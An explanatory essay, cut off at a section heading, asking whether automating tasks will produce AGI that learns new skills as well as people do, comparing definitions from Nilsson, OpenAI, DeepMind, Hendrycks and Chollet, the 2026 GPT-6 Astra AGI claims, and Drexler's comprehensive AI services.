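# Whether advances in automation will produce artificial general intelligence that learns new skills as well as people do

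## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on details, including whether such a system must also learn as people do. Automation means having a machine do a task that a person would otherwise do. One forecast is that as AI systems take over more tasks, this progress will lead to AGI, which will then learn new skills at least as well as people do.

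The claim has two parts. The automation claim is that advances in automating tasks will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The learning claim is that this AGI will learn unfamiliar skills at least as well as people do.

Automation could produce AGI that doesn't learn new skills as well as people do, and AGI that does could come from somewhere else. Suppose developers train a single model on every task in today's offices until it does each one to a professional standard. If AGI is defined only by what a system can do, that model is AGI, and automation produced it. But when the tax rules change, a clerk can read the new guidance and adjust in an afternoon, while the developers have to collect several thousand worked examples and train the model again. The second case could arise from research on the brain. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, distinguished writing programs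 that mimic intelligent behaviour from simulating how the human intellect works, as the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson (2010) recounts in his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*. If brain simulation succeeded before much office work had been automated, the result would be a machine that learns like a person, and advances in automation would have contributed little to it.

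If the definition of AGI includes human-like learning, the claim that AGI will learn new skills as well as people do is true by definition. The forecast then depends entirely on the claim that advances in automation will produce AGI, and that claim becomes much harder to believe.

A task is a piece of work whose result someone can judge, such as filling in a customs form or winning a game of chess, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A skill is the ability to do a task reliably. Learning here means skill acquisition, or becoming able to do a task that one could not do before, through instruction, examples or practice. People and machines differ in how much of each they need, and researchers call a learner sample-efficient if it needs little. The definition of automation above covers only who does the task, but most of the disagreement is about how the machine acquired the skill.

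### A chess program and an apprentice

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) treats Deep Blue as a classic case of narrow AI, because it could not apply its skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

A joiner's apprentice can learn one skill after another without anyone having to rebuild her. She spoils some wood in her first week, but the joiner shows her how to cut a mortise and corrects her grip, and after a few dozen attempts her joints hold. When the firm wins a contract for staircases in spring, she learns to make those more quickly because she can already read a drawing and knows how oak behaves. When the office manager falls ill, she learns the invoicing software too. Adams and colleagues point out that Watson, the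 IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, would have needed new programming and human scoring of data before its technology could be used for insurance or call-centre work. They liken this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new type of task.

A high score is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using an ability that would have served for many other things. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this inference fails for a machine that became competent in some other way. People use planning, memory and study to master chess, but a machine may not need any of these to play well, and in Chollet's words "there is no clear path from the specific to the general."

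Able researchers once expected success at chess to be a major step towards general machine intelligence. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects some of their statements. Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Newell's group also cautioned, more accurately, as it turned out, that there might be a trick to chess, a device as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg, and just as effective.

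A machine that learns from data may be closer to a human learner than Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote its chess knowledge in by hand, but the learning alone does not show this. Chollet imagines a deliberately crude system, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one on record and repeats the stored action. Given unlimited practice data, such a table could "solve" any video game while hardly generalising at all. He also cites a real system, OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It played a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

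Developers can therefore make a system skilled by building in knowledge or giving it enormous amounts of practice, and skill gained this way is little evidence of how the system would cope with something new. Chollet also judged in 2019 that deep learning systems in general were limited in this way. He was judging the systems of the time, and the warning against inferring broader ability from skill does not depend on that judgment.

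### Nilsson's employment test

The best-known attempt to tie human-level AI to paid work is Nilsson's 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" According to the opening of its abstract, which Adams and colleagues reprint, real human-level AI would necessarily imply that machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do.

From this Nilsson drew a test to replace Alan Turing's, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the passage at length. To pass the "employment test", AI programs must perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. His sample of these jobs, drawn from a public list, America's Job Bank, includes paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor.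 Many of these are physical, so the test requires more than a definition of AGI limited to cognitive tasks would. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, given that humans do all of them.

He also loosened the test to require only that machines be able to do the jobs, whether or not employers have actually handed them over, since many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI notes this point in adopting the test as its own working definition. The result therefore doesn't depend on wages, regulation or employers' habits.

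Nilsson argued that researchers should pursue automation by building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, and be taught, any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose machine for each job. Such a system would start with minimal though still extensive built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning.

Nilsson had been arguing for this for a decade. His book recounts that in 1995 he called for "habile" systems that could learn to use tools as people do. In 1996 he set the challenge of building a robot to run errands in an ordinary office building and keeping it working for a year without sending it back to the factory for reprogramming. He thought its builders could not anticipate every task the occupants would request, so the robot would have to learn some of them on the job. He drew the method from Turing, who proposed in 1950 simulating a child's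 mind and then educating it, and from Marvin Minsky, who argued in 1961 that a learning system needs a graded sequence of problems, each within reach of the methods it developed on earlier ones.

The employment test supports the automation claim less than it first appears to. Nilsson argues that a machine with human-level intelligence can do most paid work, but the forecast needs the converse, that machines able to do most paid work would have human-level intelligence. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, since someone may have been washing a car. Nilsson's book says that human-level AI implies "(at least)" knowing how to build machines that do what people now do for pay, which allows that it may require more. His warning against special-purpose systems would also have been pointless if such systems could never automate anything.

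The test's scoring has the same gap. If machines can do 60 per cent of the jobs on the list, that same score could come from nine hundred separate products, each built by its own engineering team, or from one system that learned each job from a few weeks of instruction. The difference would show only when a new job appeared, and the test includes only existing jobs.

MIRI suggests making the test concrete with a vocational exam for every economically important job, but concedes that this is unfair because probably no single human could pass them all. Many unusually skilled people might pass nearly any one of the exams if they had a lifetime to train for it. The standard therefore rests on the human ability to learn jobs, which a count of jobs done measures only indirectly.

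Automation may still count as evidence. If AGI would make automation of most paid work nearly certain, then seeing that automation should raise anyone's confidence in AGI somewhat. How much depends on how likely the same automation would have been without AGI, which people disagree about. A failure to automate is stronger evidence, because Nilsson's conditional implies that human-level AI has not arrived if machines still cannot do most paid tasks. Nilsson left open whether machines that could do those tasks would have human-level AI. In his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), he listed skills that researchers had programmed separately, among them game playing, theorem proving and expert judgement, and asked whether some combination would add up to human-level AI. He wrote that "we'll have to wait and see" which of the field's approaches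 would succeed.

### How a language model is made, and where it can learn

The current debate centres on large language models, which do not fit neatly into either of Nilsson's categories. They are general-purpose, but most of their training takes place before anyone uses them.

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Its making begins with pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of *T* tokens, training adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce the average penalty

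L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If it gave that token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, about 4.6. After each batch of text an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Nobody tells the model about grammar, tax law or Python. It acquires what it needs of them because they help with prediction. The quantity of text runs to trillions of tokens, far more than a person could read in a lifetime.

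Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers. After that comes reinforcement learning, which is more like practice. The model attempts a task many times, such as writing a program to a specification. A scoring procedure rates each attempt, perhaps by running the program against a set of tests, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Developers can repeat this on a vast scale when a reliable automatic score exists, but not when the only judge is an experienced person who needs a month to see how things turned out.

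Developers normally stop changing the model's weights once they release it. The model can still improve within a session by using the material in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. If it is shown three invoices in a firm's unusual format, it will probably be able to produce a fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so the next session starts without the material unless somebody saved it.

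Stored notes are meant to save the material. The software around the model, often called its harness, can keep a written record of what worked and later put the relevant parts back into the context window. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) that repairs programs, revises a written skill in response to feedback and retrieves it for later tasks. However, a rule learned from one kind of bug can turn up in the instructions for another kind, where it does not belong. Stored notes can still help. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights and an external memory used verdicts on its results, and later corrections, to solve 22 of 84 tasks that had previously gone unsolved.

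The remaining place for learning is the weights themselves, if developers keep updating them after release. The model must then take in new material without damaging what it already does well, a problem researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can learn through a well-managed memory instead, so escaping the dilemma does not strictly require constantly changing the weights. It concedes that a growing, unmanaged history dilutes useful signals and slows the system down. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares updating weights with using memory under a common procedure and finds that the two can work together, because reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can improve how an agent uses its stored experience.

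The apprentice learns on the job, so the natural comparison is with what an AI system learns through context, notes and later updates. But a company could also collect its model's failures every month and retrain it, and customers would see a system that keeps getting better at new things. Whether the model or the company learned depends on whether the developers count as part of the system. Chollet observes that a system's generalisation also looks different once its developers are included. For the learning claim, it seems right to leave them out, because a person who needed a team of engineers for every new skill would not seem like a quick learner.

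People have proposed three routes from automation to AGI. Developers could keep building narrow systems until together they cover everything people do. They could train one system on so many different tasks that it develops a general ability to handle tasks it wasn't trained on. Or they could automate AI research and have the automated researchers find the better learner. This third route is close to Good's 1965 argument, which Nilsson quotes, that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines.

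## How researchers and laboratories define human-level general capability

Whether any of those routes leads to AGI depends on what counts as AGI, and two early definitions both include learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to Mark Gubrud. In a 1997 paper, he used it for systems that rival the human brain, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book's definition includes learning to solve new problems that the systems "didn't know about at the time of their creation."

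Many later definitions omit learning or give it a minor role. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, groups existing definitions by what counts as an achievement under each. Two definitions of "human-level" capability fall into different groups if one is based on completed tasks and the other on how efficiently the system learned to do them.

### Useful work and human percentiles

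OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This resembles Nilsson's employment test but sets a higher bar, since Nilsson required machines only to do the jobs acceptably.

Aguilera Briones points out that the Charter's wording does not specify where an occupation begins and ends, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, or what the work may cost. Suppose a system drafts leases faster and more accurately than a junior solicitor, but a partner still has to read every lease because a few contain serious mistakes. One assessor could decide that the system has outperformed the junior solicitor, while another could decide that it can't yet do the job, and both conclusions would be consistent with the Charter.

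In 2024 OpenAI gave its staff a five-level scale of AI capability. According to Fortune (2024), the levels are conversational chatbots, human-level problem solving, agents that take actions, AI that aids invention, and AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. None of the levels is labelled AGI, so the scale doesn't show when a system would meet the Charter's definition of AGI.

Some definitions of AGI are based on how much money it can make. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. Aguilera Briones makes a related objection to all economic definitions: an employer may replace a worker with a machine because it is cheap, even if it does not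 match the worker's abilities, and a machine may match people at things nobody pays for. Such definitions are still reasonable for forecasts about jobs.

The definition in OpenAI's Charter does not require a system to learn new skills as well as people do. A system that its developers had to retrain for each new occupation could still meet it.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues presented in 2023, replaces the single threshold with a grid of performance and breadth. An "emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Breadth separates narrow systems from general ones. The paper compares systems with people who have the relevant skill, so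 the standard for English prose is the writing of fluent, literate adults.

Morris and colleagues require a general system to perform a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills. They consider metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality. The grid therefore gives learning a firmer place than the Charter does, but it doesn't separately measure how much practice a system needed to learn a skill. A system that matched the median skilled translator after reading a grammar book would get the same translation rating as one that needed a million translated pages.

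Aguilera Briones reports that the framework placed the leading language models of its time at "emerging" and that no public system had yet reached "competent," the level closest to most earlier ideas of AGI. He also notes that Morris and colleagues described a suitable set of tests but did not supply one. An assessor who wants to place a new model on the grid therefore has to choose the tasks first, and can choose ones that favor the model.

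### Profiles of abilities

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory classifies human mental abilities. It is based on more than a century of research in which psychologists gave people batteries of tests and worked out statistically which scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues use the theory to choose in advance the tasks for judging an AI. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult.

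Their scheme takes ten broad abilities from the theory and gives each 10 percentage points. It divides each ability's points among narrower abilities, and a system earns them by doing the kinds of task that psychologists use to test people. A total of 100 per cent means AGI. The totals for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, break down as follows.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
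|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, spread across seven of the ten abilities, but neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues define this as the ability to retain new information from recent experience. They give 4 points for linking unrelated pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for remembering things word for word. Their sample questions are modest by human standards. The system has to recall a grocery list, describe the main conflict in a film the user showed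 it last weekend, and format a balance sheet according to a standard that came up earlier in the week.

One of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning also relates to learning. It is for adaptation, which the scheme illustrates with a card-sorting test in which the test-taker has to discover an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 got 7 of the 10 reasoning points, but not this one.

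Hendrycks and colleagues give their ten components equal weight but concede that other weightings would be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90 per cent despite having a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each component alongside the total. Below 100 per cent, only the component scores help in judging whether a system learns new skills as well as people do. A total of 100 per cent guarantees some learning, since the system must be able to keep new information, but the guarantee is weak because retaining information does not show that a system could learn a skill such as joinery.

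The scheme has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the exact questions, but two careful graders can arrive at different totals. Few people seem to have published totals. A copy dated 19 August 2026 of the project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The zeros for memory therefore describe models from 2023 and 2025, and are poor evidence about their successors.

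A newer system might also score points for memory in a way that Hendrycks and colleagues distrust. They call strengths that cover up a weakness "capability contortions." For instance, users paste all of a firm's files into a long context window because the model can't remember them from one day to the next. They think this is expensive and fails on work that builds up context over days or weeks, and that searching a database can't replace memory of one's own experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

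An assistant that writes the grocery list to a file and reads the file a week later would do what the sample question requires. Whether it should get the points depends on whether the grader is scoring the result or the mechanism, and the scheme's examples and commentary support different answers.

Burnell and colleagues' framework covers what a system can accomplish and leaves aside how it does so. They recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a test is meant to measure memory for historical events and the system looks them up online, the test measures its ability to search instead. The researchers argue that the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

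Their framework also has ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. An evaluator gives the system and a group of people the same tasks, which are kept out of the system's training. The people should be a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The system's result for each faculty is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms.

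Burnell and colleagues keep the percentages for the ten faculties separate instead of adding them up. A system above the median on all ten has matched at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten has matched almost everyone. A system that is brilliant at reasoning but poor at learning has a clear gap in its profile. They expect such a system to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, though they say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work.

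The framework distinguishes six kinds of learning, and the joiner's apprentice might use all of them in her first month. She watches the joiner work (observational learning), gets faster with practice (procedural learning), and gives up a grip that keeps spoiling the wood (reinforcement learning). She connects a smell with a particular timber (associative learning), sees what different joints have in common (concept formation), and picks up the vocabulary of the trade (language learning). The framework treats memory as a separate faculty, so if she learns to set a plane on Monday and has forgotten how by Friday, her memory has failed rather than her learning.

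In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues add that a robust system should be able to learn new skills over time and retain them. Of all the frameworks for measuring performance or ability, theirs covers learning most fully but is also the furthest from producing a verdict. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues list learning among the areas that lack good tests.

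Definitions also differ in the people they compare a system with. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues use people who finished school. A system that is better at chemistry than half of the people who finished school may still be worse than almost every working chemist, so it can be above the median for one group but not the other.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

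For Chollet, skill is what a learner ends up with, and intelligence is how efficiently the learner turns what it started with and what it experienced into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. His 2019 paper expresses this as a formula. With some of the indices left out, it is

I = Avg_T [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C p_C · GD / (P + E) ].

The average runs over all the tasks *T* in some range, such as the tasks people can learn. For each task, *θ* is the level of skill to reach and *ω* is the value the assessor puts on that task. *C* is a curriculum, a course of practice that gets the learner to that level, and *p* is how probable that curriculum is. The fraction at the end contains the main idea:

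- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the practice material did not already give away.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that was in the system before it started.
- *E* is experience, the amount of relevant new information the learner received along the way, relative to the size of the solution.

Chollet measures all three by the length of computer programs. If *H(S)* is the length of the shortest program that solves the task at the required level, then generalisation difficulty is

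GD = H(S | S_train) / H(S),

where the top line is how much program is left to write for someone who already has the shortest program that does best on the practice material. If the practice covered everything in the final test, nothing is left to write and *GD* is zero. If the practice was no help at all, *GD* is one.

In an example with invented numbers, two learners learn to classify goods for customs, and both classify 90 per cent of new items correctly, so *θ* is 0.9 for each. The task's value is 1, each learner has only one possible curriculum, and generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Both learners start with a fifth of what they need, so *P* is 0.2. The first learner reaches the target with *E* = 0.3 and the second with *E* = 2.8.

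First learner: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.90

Second learner: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.15

Both learners would get the same mark on an exam, but on Chollet's measure the first is six times as intelligent for this task. The second learner's experience adds up to more than one whole solution because information a learner fails to absorb counts again when it reappears.

A third learner is a program whose designers wrote most of the customs tariff into it, so *P* is 0.8 and *E* is only 0.1. It needed less practice than either of the others, but its score is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.50, well below the first learner's, because the formula counts the knowledge its designers supplied against it. If the exam had consisted of items from the practice book, *GD* and everyone's scores would have been close to zero, which is why Chollet's lookup table can play well and still count as hardly intelligent.

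The definition captures the learning claim better than any other, but nobody can apply it exactly, because there is no general procedure for finding the length of the shortest program that does a job. A language model could also look like a very slow learner or a fast one, depending on when measurement starts. If it starts before pretraining, the trillions of tokens count as experience, which has no upper limit, and the model's score could be tiny. If it starts on the day of release, everything the model absorbed in pretraining counts as priors, whose value can never exceed one because a system can't begin with more than the whole solution. People pose a similar problem, because an adult brings evolution and twenty years of schooling to a new task.

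Researchers therefore use substitutes, and the best known is the series of ARC-AGI benchmarks, which grew out of Chollet's paper. People find the puzzles in these benchmarks easy, and the designers try to make them unlike anything in a system's training. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the third generation tests whether a system can explore an environment, form a model of how it works, identify a goal from sparse rewards, and plan and carry out the steps to reach it. Designers can control the experience a system gets during such a test, but they can only try to control what it already knows.

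Chollet's formula ranks learners but sets no threshold for AGI. Anyone who wants to call a learner AGI has to decide how its score should compare with a person's, and over which tasks.

### Definitions that are too loose or too tight

Aguilera Briones warns that a definition of AGI can be too loose or too strict. Someone who defines AGI by performance can choose the tasks after seeing what the systems are good at, and existing systems may then pass trivially. Someone who defines it by learning efficiency may tie it so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle that the test measures skill at those puzzles. Defenders of this approach answer that the puzzles are varied and that ordinary people solve them easily, so a system that fails must lack a real ability. He finds this answer reasonable but thinks that setting such a strict standard is still a choice.

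He illustrates the problem with a claim he assembled from the public debate: current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only performance-based definitions could support the claim, and only if the tasks were chosen favourably. The systems fell short on Hendrycks and colleagues' profile and on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and were below "competent" on DeepMind's grid. He found too little evidence to decide whether the claim holds under economic definitions. He chose the definitions, rated them and ran the test alone, and he acknowledges that independent raters have not yet tried his method.

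The warning about loose definitions doesn't depend on his ratings, since a claimant who picks the exam can pass it. The warning about tight ones applies to the benchmark more than to Chollet's definition, because the formula averages over whatever range of tasks the assessor chooses. A narrow set of puzzles samples that range poorly, so a system could do well on it and still learn bookkeeping slowly. When Aguilera Briones made his comparison, the best 2025 competition entry had solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and the danger seemed to be that good systems would fail. Scores on the newer ARC-AGI-3 are much higher, so there is now also a danger that a system will pass without being a good general learner.

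Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, recounts how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap dealt with a similar confusion over the word "probability." Scholars kept attacking one another's definitions until Carnap concluded that they were talking about two things, how strongly evidence supports a statement and how often something happens in the long run, and that neither could replace the other. Chen goes on to look for a single best definition of intelligence, and settles on the ability to predict and to benefit from one's predictions. But "AGI" may be more like "probability," with some people using it for a system that can do what people do and others for a system that can learn what people learn. If so, better evidence about the first will not settle an argument about the second.

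### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

The definitions were tested publicly on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. At the news conference, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. He also hedged, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

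Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web (2026) points out that the rest of his post was about the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra. His commercial interest in the announcement doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to want better evidence. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Fortune (2026), but his September post didn't mention that standard.

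The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions," as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports. Marcus is a co-author of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but he pointed to a different standard, a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. A system would have to:

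- follow a new film and discuss its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
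- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Ten separate systems would not qualify, though the bet allows some tailoring to each task. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide who wins.

On 10 September the AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The review notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. It compares the public evidence on Astra with a long list of proposed tests, including Nilsson's, and identifies what that evidence does and doesn't cover. For Turing's imitation game, for instance, it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The review also does not credit Astra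 with OpenAI's proposed proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, because OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and Astra had helped to formalise and check it.

The table below applies this section's definitions to Astra. A system fails a test only if it took the test and fell short, not if it was never given the test.

| Definition | What Astra would have to do | Evidence | Status |
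|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows (OpenAI's figure) | Not tested across the economy |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Reach the median of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Results on many separate benchmarks, no agreed set of tasks | Not tested as a whole |
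| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% on ten abilities | None for Astra on the project page of August 2026; GPT-5 scored 57% | Not tested; GPT-5 failed |
| Burnell and colleagues | Beat the median of a human sample on all ten faculties | The paper scores no real system | Not tested |
| Chollet | Learn new tasks as efficiently as people | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Partly measured; no pass mark |
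| Marcus and Brundage | Do eight of the ten tasks | Related results on code and on checking proofs | Undecided; the bet runs to the end of 2027 |
| Huang in March 2026 | Create a $1 billion company | No known case | Not demonstrated |

Astra has neither met nor outright failed any of these definitions. Brockman and Huang needed positive evidence for their claim, which they can't get from tests that nobody has run. Because those tests are missing, their critics haven't refuted the claim either. Live Science quotes Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, which reported Astra's best result, as saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

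Some definitions are easier for a critic to use against Astra than others. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks and Burnell and colleagues require a good result on every faculty, so one clear failure would disqualify Astra. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects such failures. He told Information Age he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he had no test result to report.

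A single failure is weak evidence that a system falls short of the Charter's definition, because "most" work allows many exceptions. The broader evidence is mixed. A score of 41.4 per cent on a set of business workflows doesn't suggest that a system outperforms people at most paid work, but nobody has shown that those workflows represent the economy. Live Science also reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on workplace tasks from 44 occupations, which makes it hard to argue that Astra in particular was the first model to meet the definition.

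Forrester objects that Marcus's standard is too demanding, because several of its ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The scoring supports this objection. Three of the tasks call for work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A system that completed only the other seven would fall one short of the threshold of eight, so to pass it must do at least one thing that almost no human can do.

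The same threshold requires little evidence that a system can learn. Only the video-game task directly tests how quickly a system picks up something new, and Brundage could still win the bet if a system failed that task but passed eight of the other nine. Marcus and Brundage also suggest a budget of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. That is reasonable for finding out what AI can do by the end of 2027, but the engineers adapting the system would be doing part of the learning themselves.

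## Arguments about whether automating tasks produces a general learner

An AI system that needs engineers to adapt it to every new task isn't much of a learner by itself. But machines might come to do that engineering too, and a large enough collection of narrow systems could then keep acquiring skills, even if no single system learned the way people do. AI laboratories are instead betting that one model will become a good learner if it practises enough different tasks.

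### Services that build other services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the idea of a general collection, which he called comprehensive AI services. A service is a task, such as translating a letter or planning a self-driving car's route, that a system performs for a person or another program. In Drexler's view, the collection amounts to general intelligence once it includes the service of developing new services.

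Suppose a museum wants a system to catalogue its old glass negatives. One development service interprets the request and collects the curators' preferences about which details to record. Others propose a design, gather examples, train a model and test it. Another monitors the released system for mistakes and arranges upgrades. The finished system catalogues competently but may never learn anything again. The ability to acquire the skill belonged to the pool of development services, which Drexler describes as "not itself a thing or an agent."

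This argument depends on separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning well and an expert intelligent for performing well. They rarely need to distinguish the two, since human experts became competent by learning and usually keep learning. But Drexler points out that an expert given a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate learning from competence. They can train a system, freeze it and copy it to a million machines that don't need to learn anything themselves. A fleet of cars can pool data from a day's driving, and a central service can use it to upgrade them all. A powerful learning algorithm also doesn't guarantee competence, because it still needs time, information and computing to learn each particular skill.

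Drexler argues that automation leads to such a collection because advances in AI will let machines gradually take over all human tasks. Those tasks include the parts of AI research and development that people still do, including the work of building systems for new purposes.

The argument is valid, but Drexler assumes most of the automation claim in his opening premise, which he adopts "by hypothesis." The premise covers all human tasks, including learning an unfamiliar job, so anyone who doubts that machines will manage that will reject it. The argument does show that if machines took over every task, including development, general capability would follow without anyone building a single general agent. Drexler expected fundamental innovations in AI to depend on human insight for some time.

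If machines did all the development, it would seem fair to count the whole pool as one learner, since no human engineers would be involved. But if the pool needed 200,000 labelled negatives to build its cataloguer, it would be a far less efficient learner than a new volunteer who needed thirty and an afternoon. Drexler's model sets no limit on the data that development may use. He counts it as an advantage that developers can use far more information and computing to build a service than the service needs when it runs, but this doesn't help a museum that owns only 3,000 negatives.

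Language models became general before most tasks had a narrow system of their own. Developers pretrained single models on all sorts of text, and those models could summarise, translate and write code after a little further training, or with instructions alone. If AI became general by adding one narrow system to another, this breadth would have come late, after developers had automated most kinds of work separately. Researchers call these models foundation models because other people build on them. Building on them also costs less than building a thousand separate systems, each of which would have to learn English from the beginning.

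Drexler accepted much of this when he revisited his report after the release of GPT-4. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could provide many different services. He thought they had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his 2019 argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services, and that general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed. He still thought the services picture described how people use AI, because developers keep adapting general models to particular roles.

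His distinction between learning and competence has proved more accurate than his picture of specialised systems, since developers still normally freeze a model's weights before anyone uses it.

### Practice in thousands of environments

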